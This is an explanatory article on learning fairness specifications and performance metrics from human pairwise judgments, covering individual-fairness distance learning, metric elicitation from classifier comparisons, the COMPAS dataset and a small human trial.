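# Learning behavioural specifications from human comparisons: evidence from learned fairness metrics

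## Why specifications are learned from comparisons

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough that someone can check a system against it. Engineers usually write one before they build. For example, a lift must not move while its doors are open. Some requirements are hard to state this precisely. Most people can recognise an unfair decision, but few can state the rule it broke. Researchers can instead show people pairs of cases, record their comparisons, and fit a formula to the answers, which then serves as the specification. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat people fairly, have worked on this procedure since about 2018.

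*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from tennis. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange in the 2018 US Open final, another player, James Blake, wrote on Twitter that he had said worse without being penalised. By comparing the two cases, Blake made clear that Williams should have received at least as much leniency as he had, without giving a general rule for what players may say to umpires. An earlier paper, *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018), describes a regulator in the same position, who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot quantify it.

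### What makes a specification usable

Blake's remark settles how to compare one pair of players. A specification built from many such remarks must meet three requirements. It must cover cases that no judge has seen, where a "judge" is anyone who answers the questions. Someone must be able to check a model against it and get a definite answer. And the people whose views it represents must be willing to endorse its verdicts, including those on new cases.

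A specification can easily meet two of these requirements and fail the third. A list of a judge's answers about fifty pairs is easy to check, and the judge presumably stands by it, but it doesn't cover a fifty-first pair. "Treat like cases alike" covers every case and nobody objects to it, but a program can't check whether a model follows it. Statistical parity requires the people who receive a given decision to have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. It covers new cases and a program can check it, but *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives examples in which parity holds and the outcome is still blatantly unfair to an individual.

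Judges may not endorse a formula even when it is learned from their own answers. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes a way to approximate a judge's sense of distance from a limited number of questions. Ilvento concedes that the approximation may place person a closer to c than to b even when every judge said a was closer to b. She also considers a case where judges agree with one another but no learning procedure manages to extend their agreement to new people. She suggests this failure may be a sign that humans should stay involved in the decision.

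### Individual fairness and the missing distance

Most of this work starts from the definition that Dwork and colleagues gave. Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment, relative to a stated similarity metric: a function d that gives the distance between two people, from 0 to 1, for the task at hand. A classifier M, a program that sorts people into outcomes, gives each person a probability of each outcome. For every pair of people x and y, the definition requires

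D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two chances of a yes.

Suppose two loan applicants are at distance 0.1. The model gives the first a score of 0.7, meaning a 70 per cent chance of a loan, and the second a score of 0.5. The gap of 0.2 exceeds 0.1, so the model violates the definition. The lender could fix this by raising the second score to 0.6 or by lowering the first to 0.6. Either change satisfies the definition equally well, and so does refusing everyone. Jung and colleagues illustrate the point with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that police at the Columbia University protests in the 1960s had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit him without provocation but were doing the same to everyone else.

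Individual fairness is appealing because it guarantees each person treatment close to that of anyone similar to her. Under a rule about group averages, as Ilvento observes, someone who fares badly knows only that a member of another group also fared badly, or that a member of her own group fared well. Researchers nevertheless worked mostly with group definitions. Gillen and colleagues attribute this largely to individual fairness requiring the designer to know in advance how to measure the similarity between people. Dwork and colleagues had called access to such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and expected a regulator to impose one or a civil rights organisation to propose one. Eight years later, Ilvento wrote of individual fairness that the need for a task-specific metric "has prevented its use in practice".

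A fairness metric is hard to write by hand partly because of the number of comparisons. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, and someone has to justify a number for each. Subtracting one file from another doesn't give the right number, because the same entry can mean different things. In Ilvento's example, a year away from school after an illness is unlike a year's suspension. Another option is to use the quantity the model already predicts, so that two people count as similar if they are equally likely to repay. Gillen and colleagues object that this ties fairness to the lender's idea of merit. It leaves no room for a policy that favours a disadvantaged group to correct for past discrimination, or for the view that traits people cannot change should not count.

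In this literature, "metric" can mean a similarity metric, which gives the distance between two people, or a performance metric, which scores a whole classifier, for example by weighing its kinds of error. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians et al., 2019) describes a doctor who has some sense of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, and recovers that trade-off from her preferences between pairs of classifiers. The paper calls this metric elicitation. Ilvento's "metric learning", despite the similar name, concerns distances between people.

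### Ways of putting the question

Researchers put several kinds of question to judges, and each kind of answer gives the fitting procedure something different to work with.

| Query | Example | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | How likely is this person to reoffend, from 1 to 5? | A number for one case |
| Comparison of two | Which of these two classifiers is better? | An order between two options |
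| Triplet query | Is a more similar to b or to c? | An order between two distances |
| Same-treatment question | Should these two people receive the same outcome? | A requirement on one named pair |

Ilvento mostly uses triplet queries and adds a small number of questions that ask for a distance directly. She treats the distance questions as harder to answer, since few people have practice giving consistent numerical distances. Jung and colleagues extend the same-treatment question to four options: the two people must receive the same outcome, the first must do at least as well as the second, the second must do at least as well as the first, or there is no constraint. The two middle options go beyond Dwork's definition, in which distance is symmetric and so cannot favour either person.

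Gillen and colleagues ask even less of the judge, who looks at decisions as the system makes them and names the pairs that the system treated too differently, without saying by how much. They assume that the judge's objections are based on a distance of a known mathematical form. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) keeps the judge but drops this assumption.

### Why ask for comparisons

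The usual argument for learning from comparisons is that people compare more reliably than they rate, which has a basis in experimental psychology. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater start from the finding that people are surprisingly poor at identifying individual stimuli that vary along one dimension, even though they can tell the same stimuli apart well. They propose that people have no stored scale of magnitudes and instead judge each stimulus by how it differs from the ones before it.

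*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) tested this more directly in seven crowdsourcing experiments. Each randomly assigned 100 online workers either to score items or to compare them, and the researchers then converted the scores into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. Direct comparison produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all seven. When workers judged the areas of circles, the error rate was 6 per cent for comparison and 17 per cent for scoring, and the median times were 98 and 181 seconds. Two of the tasks had no right answer, so they are the most similar to judging fairness, and "error" in them meant disagreement among workers. Comparison did better than scoring for the relevance of search results (31 per cent against 35) and slightly worse for advertising taglines (44 against 42).

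Newer work on matters of taste favours comparison more clearly. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings, with five experts to each category of painting. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured from 0 to 1 by Kendall's W, was 0.795 when they compared and 0.697 when they rated. They had made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments, and the difference tended to be larger on the more subjective qualities. In a small study with eight raters, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that comparing captions was faster than rating them and produced more agreement.

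None of these experiments asked people to judge who deserves the same treatment, so the advantage of comparisons for that question is an extrapolation. Ilvento "anticipates" that triplet queries will be easier, and Jung and colleagues "believe" that their pair questions are. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, accept that relative judgments may be easier to make, but point out that absolute ones are often easier to obtain because organisations already hold records of them. They therefore collected ratings and derived triplets from them, so that, for example, someone rated 2 counts as closer to someone rated 3 than to someone rated 5.

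Comparisons also produce an order without a scale, which is a drawback for a specification. To place their rankings on a scale from 1 to 5, Zhao and colleagues needed ratings on which the experts agreed. Individual fairness has the same problem. If a judge finds a more similar to b than to c, the distances from a to b and from a to c could be 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2 and 0.6. A model whose scores for a and b differ by 0.15 violates the definition under the first pair of distances and satisfies it under the second. No number of triplet answers can determine which pair is correct, so Ilvento still needs some numerical questions.

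### Two formulas that recur

Many of the studies that fit a distance choose a Mahalanobis distance. It describes each person by a list of numbers, takes the differences between two lists, and weights those differences and their combinations by a matrix M:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)).

Suppose the lists hold a defendant's number of convictions and age in decades, and M gives convictions a weight of 1, age a weight of 4 and the combination of the two a weight of −1. If one defendant has three more convictions than another and is ten years older, the squared distance is 1·3² + 4·1² + 2·(−1)·3·1 = 7, so the distance is about 2.6. If the defendant with three more convictions is instead ten years younger, the last term changes sign, the sum is 19 and the distance is about 4.4. This M fits the view that a longer record counts for less in someone who has had longer to acquire it. Learning the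 distance means finding the entries of M that best reproduce the judges' answers. Someone must then rescale the result to fit scores between 0 and 1.

A matrix can also cancel differences entirely. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022), a paper on proving that a network is fair, one choice of M does this for differences along directions in the data associated with sensitive features. But no choice of M can make the same difference count for more or less depending on where it starts, so the distance from no convictions to three always equals the distance from twenty to twenty-three.

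The Bradley–Terry model deals with choices between two options. It gives each option a hidden score w, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j rises with the difference between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵢ − wⱼ)).

If i scores 1.5 and j scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the chance that a judge favours i is about 73 per cent. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same chance, because only the difference matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. If 73 of 100 answers favour i, those scores are about 1 apart. The model allows for a judge who contradicts herself, since it treats every answer as partly a matter of chance.

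Developers of language models collect the same kind of judgment by showing a person two responses to one request and asking which is better. They then train a reward model on many such choices to score outputs, usually using the Bradley–Terry model to relate the choices to the scores.

### The COMPAS data

Several of the fairness studies draw their cases from the same set of criminal records. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, from 1 to 10. Some US courts consult it when deciding whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports error rates for the 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up. Among those with no later arrest, the tool had rated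 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica acknowledged that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputes the analysis.

The dataset is attractive for research on comparisons because each record is short enough to read at a glance. The version that Jung and colleagues used has 5,829 records. Each lists a person's sex, age, race, three counts of juvenile offences, number of prior offences and the severity of the charge. It also includes whether the person was arrested again within two years, and 46 per cent were.

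The records have known faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that made the two-year reoffending rates in key files too high. Arrests are also an imperfect proxy for crimes, and according to Northpointe the files lack several factors that COMPAS uses. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays advice from 2021 not to demonstrate new fairness methods on these data, because results presented without context could mislead the debate on criminal justice. At least in the study by Jung and colleagues, the inflated rates matter less for the fairness judgments than for the accuracy figures, because the judges saw the descriptions but not the outcomes. The missing factors are harder to dismiss, because judges can consider only what the records show.

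## Recovering a person's trade-offs from choices between classifiers

A performance metric is easier to learn than a distance between people because, for a yes-or-no decision, one number can define it. In an example from Hiranandani and colleagues, that number is how many false alarms a doctor would accept to avoid one missed cancer. She has to accept some because, past a certain point, a program that flags patients can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Metric elicitation finds her number from her choices between programs.

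### From four entries to one angle

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier is right and wrong in each direction. In the cancer example it has four entries, each a share of all patients:

- true positives (TP): patients with cancer whom the program flags
- false negatives (FN): patients with cancer whom it misses
- false positives (FP): healthy patients whom it flags
- true negatives (TN): healthy patients whom it clears

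Two of the four numbers in the table are enough to work out the others. If 35 in every 100 patients have cancer and the program flags 30 of those 35, it misses 5. If it clears 50 of the 65 healthy patients, it flags the other 15. The pair (TP, TN) = (0.30, 0.50) therefore determines the whole table, so each classifier can be plotted as a point on a plane.

The basic method assumes that the doctor values a classifier by a weighted sum of the four entries. Since FN and FP follow from TP and TN, the sum reduces to

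φ = m₁₁·TP + m₀₀·TN + a constant,

where m₁₁ is the value of catching a cancer instead of missing it, and m₀₀ is the value of clearing a healthy patient instead of alarming her. The constant is the same for every classifier, so it can't affect a choice. Doubling both weights can't affect one either. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so they can be written as a direction:

(m₁₁, m₀₀) = (cos θ, sin θ).

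If the doctor thinks a missed cancer is seven times as bad as a false alarm, the weights are 7 to 1 and θ is about 8 degrees. At 45 degrees the two errors count equally, and the metric is ordinary accuracy.

This form ignores which people the errors affect. Two classifiers with the same confusion matrix get the same score, even if one misses cancers at random and the other misses them mostly in young women.

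### Why each direction has one best classifier

The researcher can show the doctor only points that some classifier achieves. For example, flagging everyone gives (0.35, 0) and flagging nobody gives (0, 0.65). The set of achievable points is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This is because we can combine any two classifiers by tossing a coin for each patient to decide which one to use. With a fair coin, the mixture's TP and TN are on average halfway between those of the two classifiers. A biased coin can give any other point on the line between them.

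When the doctor's weights are fixed, points with the same value of φ lie on a straight line, and higher values lie on parallel lines further out. The best achievable classifier is at the point where the last of these lines touches the set. If the edge of the set had a flat stretch, many classifiers could tie for best. Hiranandani and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the probability of cancer varies smoothly across patients, with no gaps and no group of patients who share exactly the same probability.

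The best classifier also follows a simple rule. Suppose a patient has probability η of having cancer. Flagging her is worth m₁₁ if she is ill, so it is worth m₁₁η on average. Clearing her is worth m₀₀(1 − η) on average. Flagging is at least as good when

η ≥ m₀₀ / (m₁₁ + m₀₀).

With weights of 7 to 1, the program should flag anyone whose chance of cancer is at least 1 in 8. With equal weights, it should flag only people whose chance is at least 1 in 2. Each ratio of weights has its own threshold, so we can work out the doctor's ratio from the threshold she prefers.

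### The search

As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the value the doctor puts on the classifier rises to a single peak and then falls, so a binary search can find the peak. The original algorithm searches over θ from 0 to 90 degrees, but the steps are easier to follow with thresholds.

The researcher starts with thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and asks the doctor to compare each classifier with its neighbour. A doctor with weights of 7 to 1 prefers 0.25 to 0.5, so her peak is below 0.5 and the researcher drops the upper half of the range. In the next round, the researcher uses 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, and learns that the peak is below 0.25. After five rounds, the remaining interval is about 0.03 wide and its midpoint is 0.125, which corresponds to weights of 7 to 1. Each round halves the interval, so greater precision takes few extra questions.

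Hiranandani and colleagues tested the search on simulated judges, programs that answered using weights the researchers had chosen. On artificial data, the search recovered the weights almost exactly. It did less well on real datasets, where the limited number of cases gives the edge of the achievable set small steps on which the search can get stuck. With 569 breast cancer cases, it missed the true direction by more than 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) in 79 per cent of trials. It missed by more than 0.11 radians (about 6 degrees) in 7 per cent of trials, or in 43 per cent with a different setting of the model that estimated each patient's probability. An error of 6 degrees is large for a judge who cares mostly about one kind of mistake, because it could change a 7 to 1 weighting to 4 to 1 or to about 30 to 1.

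### Which mistakes the method allows

Unlike simulated judges, people can't follow their weights perfectly. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a judge can answer wrongly only when two classifiers differ in value by less than a small amount, ε_Ω. They then prove an upper bound on the error in the recovered weights. Part of the bound depends on how finely the researcher searches, and the rest grows with the square root of ε_Ω.

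In metric elicitation, a judge who can see a difference never gets it wrong, so the researcher has no reason to repeat a question. In the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, larger differences make errors rarer but don't rule them out.

This assumption is risky in a binary search because the search never returns to a range it has dropped. The noise model doesn't cover a doctor who misreads a chart or clicks the wrong button on an easy pair. Suppose the 7-to-1 doctor mistakenly chooses 0.5 over 0.25 in the first round and answers everything else correctly. The search then continues between 0.25 and 0.75, so the result can't give a missed cancer more than three times the weight of a false alarm.

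### Ratios, groups and squares

Many common performance metrics are not weighted sums. The F-measure, which is popular when positive cases are rare, is a ratio, in its simplest form 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Such a ratio still has one best and one worst achievable classifier, but finding the best one is no longer enough to determine all the weights. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore search a second time, for the classifier the judge likes least. Each search leaves one quantity unknown, and a computer tries different values until both searches give the same metric, without asking the judge any more questions.

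The extension also assumes that the ratio stays between 0 and 1, rises with both TP and TN, and has coefficients that satisfy several other conditions. It makes the judge's task stranger too, because the second search compares classifiers that flag the patients *least* likely to be ill.

The recovered weights can be misleading too. In one test on a dataset of 19,020 cases, the true weights on TP and TN in the numerator were 0.60 and 0.40, but the method returned 0.16 and 0.84. The two formulas were still roughly proportional across the classifiers that mattered, so someone could use the recovered formula to choose a reasonable classifier, but its weights don't reliably show what the judge values. For two of the six ratio metrics tested on these data, the recovered formula also had a different best classifier from the true one.

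Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, bring in the question of who bears the errors, at least at the level of groups. They score a classifier by a cost:

cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted error rates) + λ × (weighted gaps in error rates between groups).

Here λ runs from 0, where only the overall error rate matters, to 1, where only the gap between groups matters. Suppose the only error that counts is refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it, and two groups contain equal numbers of such people. One model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them in one group and 30 per cent in the other. Its overall error rate and its gap are both 0.20, so its penalty is 0.20 for any λ. Another model wrongly refuses 25 per cent in both groups, so its penalty is 0.25 × (1 − λ). A judge who prefers the second model must have a λ above 0.2.

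The procedure recovers the parts of the formula one at a time. The researcher learns the error weights by showing the person only classifiers that make errors at the same rates in every group, so the gaps vanish. To learn the gap weights for two groups, the researcher applies a trivial rule to one group, such as refusing everyone, and varies the classifier for the other. The researcher then knows in advance which group has the higher rate of each error, so the gaps become ordinary sums and the linear search works again. A binary search then finds λ.

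All this requires the researcher to know everyone's group, to be allowed to use a separate classifier for each group, and to have at least some ability to predict outcomes in every group. The guarantees also require λ to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Some of the questions are also very odd. For example, a judge may have to choose between two lenders that both refuse every applicant from one group.

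A penalty on the plain gap treats a rise from 0 to 10 percentage points the same as a rise from 30 to 40. A judge who minds large gaps disproportionately needs a formula with squares, which Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022) provide in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*. Without groups, their metric is

φ = aᵀr + ½ rᵀBr,

where r lists the share of each class that the classifier gets right, a holds the ordinary weights, and B holds the weights on squares and products. A smooth curve looks almost straight from close up, so the researcher runs the linear search in several small regions and combines the local directions into the full formula. This works only if the judge's score is actually changing at the centre of each region. The size of the regions is a compromise. In a large region the curvature distorts the result, while in a small one the classifiers are nearly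 tied, which is exactly when the noise model lets the judge make errors. Even with only two classes the procedure takes hundreds of questions.

Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, add factors that aren't in a confusion matrix, such as a model's running cost and response time, and test their method on synthetic data. The main experiments on the group and quadratic versions likewise used simulated judges that followed the assumed formula, so they show that the mathematics works but can't show that people's preferences follow that formula. The 2022 paper lists the assumed form as a limitation and acknowledges that it gives no concrete answer to who the judges should be.

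### A trial with ten people

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) describe what they call the first practical implementation of the method in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. Hiranandani (2021) gives a fuller account of the same study in his doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*. The ten judges were 25 to 28 years old and had all reached graduate school. Five had no knowledge of machine learning, and five said they had no knowledge of healthcare.

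The researchers used a public breast cancer dataset with 699 cases, about 35 per cent of them malignant. They trained a model on half of the cases to estimate the probability of cancer, and varied the threshold to produce a range of classifiers. Each judge saw two confusion matrices side by side, described as computer systems that a doctor might use. A flow chart and a bar chart showed what each system would do with 100 patients, and each system had a button below it marked "I prefer this one". The judges first answered practice questions about the charts. Each new pair was then based on their earlier answers, and the search stopped when the interval was narrower than 0.05.

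To test the recovered metric, the researchers showed each judge fifteen more pairs of classifiers, chosen at random, without telling them that the search had ended. They then counted how often the judge chose the classifier that scored higher on the metric.

| Weight of one missed cancer, in false alarms | Judges | Agreement on the fifteen new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| About 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 7 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
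| About 6 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| About 2 | 2 | 73%, 87% |

The recovered metrics matched 136 of the 150 choices, or 91 per cent. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how good this is without a baseline. The way the test pairs were drawn gives a rough one. Hiranandani picked them at random from a circle around the point for a classifier that tosses a coin for each patient. For pairs like these, the chance that two sets of weights disagree is the angle between their directions divided by 180 degrees. Weights of 7 to 1 are only 8 degrees from a rule that counts missed cancers and ignores false alarms, so the two would disagree on about one pair in 22. Plain accuracy is 37 degrees from the 7-to-1 weights and would still agree with them on about four pairs in five.

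Fifteen such pairs are therefore weak evidence that the search found each judge's own ratio, though they are good evidence that the judges minded missed cancers more than false alarms, which every judge also said in the interviews afterwards. The ratios at the top of the table are also imprecise. For the two judges with a ratio of 31, the last interval ran from a threshold of about 0.016 to about 0.047, which covers ratios from 20 to 63.

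The interviews give some support for asking people to compare. None of the judges could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was than a false alarm, and they agreed that choosing between two charts was easier than giving a number. Most said they preferred the system with fewer missed cancers, though some also weighed the false alarms. Hiranandani noticed that judges seemed to take longer over close pairs, which would fit the noise model, but the researchers did not record response times.

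Their recommendations are mostly about the display:

- Show only the flow chart, since judges stopped looking at the bar chart after a few rounds, and perhaps only the two kinds of error.
- Start the flow chart from the patients who do and do not have cancer, so that the same totals appear on the left of both charts.
- Add rates, such as the share of cancers that the system catches.
- Use a larger number than 100 patients, because rounding made some pairs look identical or made the choice trivial.
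- Describe what each error would mean for a patient, including the financial and emotional burden and the side effects of treatment.
- Ask judges to guess the ratio directly, and use the guess as a baseline.

### Whether people can judge a confusion matrix

Leaving rates off the charts can also distort the weights that the search returns. In the practice questions, judges were uncomfortable when they had to work out how likely a system was to miss cancer in a new patient who had it. Patients would probably care about this number more than any other, but judges had to do a division to find it. A judge who can't work it out may still choose consistently, for instance by always picking the smaller number of missed cancers. The search will then return weights that describe this shortcut, which she might not endorse if she understood the consequences.

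Other evidence also suggests that these tables are hard to read. According to Hiranandani's summary, Shen and colleagues interviewed 7 people, surveyed 102, and found that non-experts struggled with the terminology and layout of a standard confusion matrix. The display in the ten-person study started from their redesigned charts, which they had evaluated with 483 people. *MLMC* (2025) reports a test in which six users answered questions using confusion matrices in a spreadsheet. Five answered the first question correctly, but only two answered the hardest one correctly. Those matrices covered cases with several labels at once, so they were harder to read than a table with four entries.

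*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026), which concerns classifiers that may give several possible answers when they are unsure, suggests showing users the models' predictions on selected sets of cases instead of asking them to compare abstract matrices, as metric elicitation does. It says that comparing matrices may be impractical because the numbers could be unrealistic. Hiranandani and colleagues do at least restrict their questions to matrices that some classifier can achieve. They also suggest avoiding the charts with A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different classifiers and treats the one that produces more engagement as the preferred one. But people may engage heavily with a system without endorsing how it trades one error against another.

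Nobody seems to have published a larger trial of the search with human judges between 2023 and 2026, so the ten-person study that Ali and colleagues presented as a workshop poster remains the main direct evidence that the method works on people. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) addresses a related question by crowdsourcing people's preferences among performance and fairness metrics for a job-matching system. The participants fell into five clusters, and only those in three of the clusters had specific preferences among the fairness metrics. This matters for the version of the search with groups, because its guarantees exclude judges who give no weight to gaps between groups (λ = 0).

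## Learning a distance between people from human judgments

A doctor's trade-off between two kinds of error can be expressed as a single number, but individual fairness needs a number for every pair of people, including people no judge has seen. Ilvento makes the task manageable by finding only a lower bound on the distance the judge has in mind for each pair, give or take a small known error.

### Why a lower bound is enough

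Individual fairness requires that two people's scores differ by no more than the distance between them. Underestimating that distance is safe, but overestimating it can let an unfair model pass. Suppose a judge would put two loan applicants at distance 0.6. If the researcher's estimate is 0.5, a model that keeps their scores within 0.5 of each other also meets the judge's standard. If the estimate is 0.8, a model could score one applicant 0.9 and the other 0.1 and still pass, although the judge would call that unfair.

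Ilvento calls an estimate of this kind a submetric. D′ is an α-submetric of the true distance D if, for every pair of people u and v,

D′(u, v) ≤ D(u, v) + α,

where α is small. Subtracting α from every estimate, and setting negative results to zero, removes even this overstatement.

Low estimates restrict the model, though. An estimate of zero for every pair is also a submetric, but it forces the model to give everyone the same score. Ilvento therefore also measures how much of the true distance the estimate preserves, for example whether it keeps at least half of the distance for 90 per cent of pairs. Individual fairness also does not require a model to give different scores to people who differ. In her example, most people would object to a tax system that charged the richest and the poorest the same rate and the middle class a different one, but the definition can allow it.

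### Measuring everyone from one person

The researcher picks one person, r, as a representative. The procedure then has three steps:

1. The judge answers triplet queries that always start from r: is r more similar to x or to y? The answers sort everyone from nearest to r to farthest. To place a new person, the researcher compares her with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where she belongs, and so on.
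2. The judge gives a numerical distance from r to the first and the last person on the list. If the two numbers differ by more than α, the researcher splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise everyone in that stretch gets the distance of its first member.
3. The researcher estimates the distance between any two people by subtracting one's distance from r from the other's and ignoring the sign.

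The second step saves the judge most of the numerical questions, which Ilvento considers the hard ones. If α is 0.1 and a stretch of forty people starts at 0.32 and ends at 0.39, all forty get 0.32 after only two numerical answers.

The third step relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose x is at distance 0.2 from r and y is at 0.7. The distance between x and y must then be at least 0.5, because otherwise the route from r to y through x would be shorter than the direct one. Rounding in the second step can raise the estimate, but never by more than α. For example, if rounding lowers one person's distance from 0.39 to 0.32 and leaves another's at 0.40, the gap between them grows from 0.01 to 0.08.

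Human judgments may not obey the triangle inequality. A judge might find x similar to r because they face the same charge, and similar to y because they are the same age, while r and y have nothing in common. If she would put x at 0.2 from both, and r and y 0.7 apart, subtracting the distances from r gives 0.5 for x and y, when she would say 0.2. This overestimate is an error in the unsafe direction, and with a single representative it would go undetected because the judge never compares x with y directly.

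Even when the inequality holds, distances from one representative don't determine how far apart two people are. Two people who are both 0.4 from r could be identical, or they could be 0.8 apart on opposite sides of r. Subtraction gives zero in both cases, so a model would have to treat the two people alike.

### Adding representatives

A second representative can separate such people. Suppose u and v are both 0.4 from r, but u is 0.1 from a second representative, s, and v is 0.6 from s. Their distances from r show that u and v are at least 0 apart, and their distances from s show that they are at least 0.5 apart. Both bounds are true, so the researcher keeps the larger one. For every pair, she keeps the largest bound across all representatives, and the result is still a submetric.

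The best representatives are close to many other people. Ilvento proves that the estimate for a pair is below the true distance by at most twice the distance from the representative to the nearer of the two people. If r is 0.05 from u, every estimate that involves u is at most 0.1 too low. Choosing representatives at random works reasonably well without any knowledge of the metric, because it tends to pick people from crowded parts of the population. Ilvento illustrates this with points scattered over a square, where 88 per cent of pairs are at least 0.4 apart. If every point has a representative within 0.1, no estimate is more than 0.2 too low, so the estimates for those pairs are at least half the true distance.

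Pairs of people who are already close can lose all of the distance between them. This matters when a decision has to distinguish between those people. Ilvento points out that a submetric might distinguish well between unqualified applicants but poorly between qualified ones, which wouldn't help someone choose among the qualified.

Fewer representatives are enough if the researcher knows the form of the metric. If people differ in only two ways that matter, and distance is measured in a straight line, as on a map, then distances from three suitable people determine anyone's position. Ilvento thinks such simple metrics are more common than they seem. A judge who compares college applicants can't keep two whole files in mind, so she probably reduces each to a few traits, such as talent and work ethic, even if she couldn't name them. This is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't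 test it on judges.

### Extending the distance to new people

So far, a judge has had to place every person on the list. To cover people the judge hasn't seen, the researcher trains classifiers on the judge's existing lists, without asking any more questions. One classifier might predict from a person's record whether that person is within 0.4 of r.

Suppose there are four such classifiers for r, at thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For a new applicant whose true distance from r is 0.7, the correct outputs are no, no, no and yes. If the first classifier wrongly outputs yes, no distance fits all four outputs, so the procedure chooses the range of distances that contradicts the fewest outputs. A distance between 0.6 and 0.8 contradicts one output, and every other range contradicts at least two. The researcher records the lower end, 0.6, and subtracts as before.

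Ilvento makes no general assumption about the form of the metric or which features matter, but she does assume that someone can train these classifiers. Most of the difficulty is in training them. If the judge's answer depends on why a student took a year off and the file doesn't give the reason, no classifier can predict the answer.

The guarantee is also weaker for new people. It no longer holds for every pair, but with high probability the estimate is too high by more than the allowed error for only a small share of pairs. The harm these errors can do also depends on their size and which pairs they affect. Ilvento notes that many small overstatements of the distance between one group and everyone else would give a hostile designer more room to discriminate than a few large ones scattered across the population.

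### What the judge must get right

The basic construction makes three assumptions about judges:

- There is one judge, or all the judges agree on every question.
- A judge doesn't change her mind while she is answering.
- Her answers are consistent, so if she says that a is closer to b than to c, her numerical distances have the same order.

Ilvento also requires a judge to be free of explicit bias and to know the field. These are strong demands. Because the procedure depends on sorting, one wrong answer early in a search can put a person in the wrong half of the list, just as one wrong click could send the search for a doctor's trade-off the wrong way. Comparing hundreds of people with the same r may also distort the judge's answers, because r becomes an anchor. Ilvento raises this problem but leaves it to whoever designs the questions.

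Her relaxed version doesn't require the judge to be perfectly precise. It uses two limits, for example 0.02 and 0.05. When two distances differ by 0.02 or less, the judge answers "too close to call". When they differ by 0.05 or more, the judge answers correctly. In between, the judge may do either. The judge's numerical answers may also be wrong by up to 0.05. The procedure groups people the judge can't tell apart, so the number of numerical questions no longer grows with the number of people.

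The relaxed version allows larger errors. For people on the list, an estimate can be wrong by up to four times the upper limit, or 0.2 in this example. For new people, the thresholds must be more than 0.1 apart and the error can reach four times the gap between them, which is more than 0.4 on a scale that ends at 1. The researcher can make the estimates safe again by subtracting that amount from each, but this would reduce every estimate below 0.4 to zero. These are worst-case figures and typical errors could be much smaller, but they show that slightly imprecise answers can reduce a lower bound to zero. The relaxed version also still assumes that judges agree and that they never get an easy question wrong.

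### Learning which differences to ignore

In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) start from different data and make stronger assumptions about the metric. They assume that a neural network has already turned each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and that the right metric is a Mahalanobis distance between embeddings. They also assume that in many areas people agree more than they disagree about what is fair, so a metric can at least capture the cases people agree on.

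Their first method is FACE, short for Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings. It needs groups of cases that deserve the same treatment, such as CVs that differ only in ways irrelevant to the job. It treats each embedding φ as a sum,

φ = Au + Bv + noise,

where u holds the sensitive attributes, v holds the relevant ones, and the matrices A and B describe how each affects the embedding. Within a group, v hardly changes, so most of the variation must come from u. FACE finds the directions in which group members vary most and removes them from the distance.

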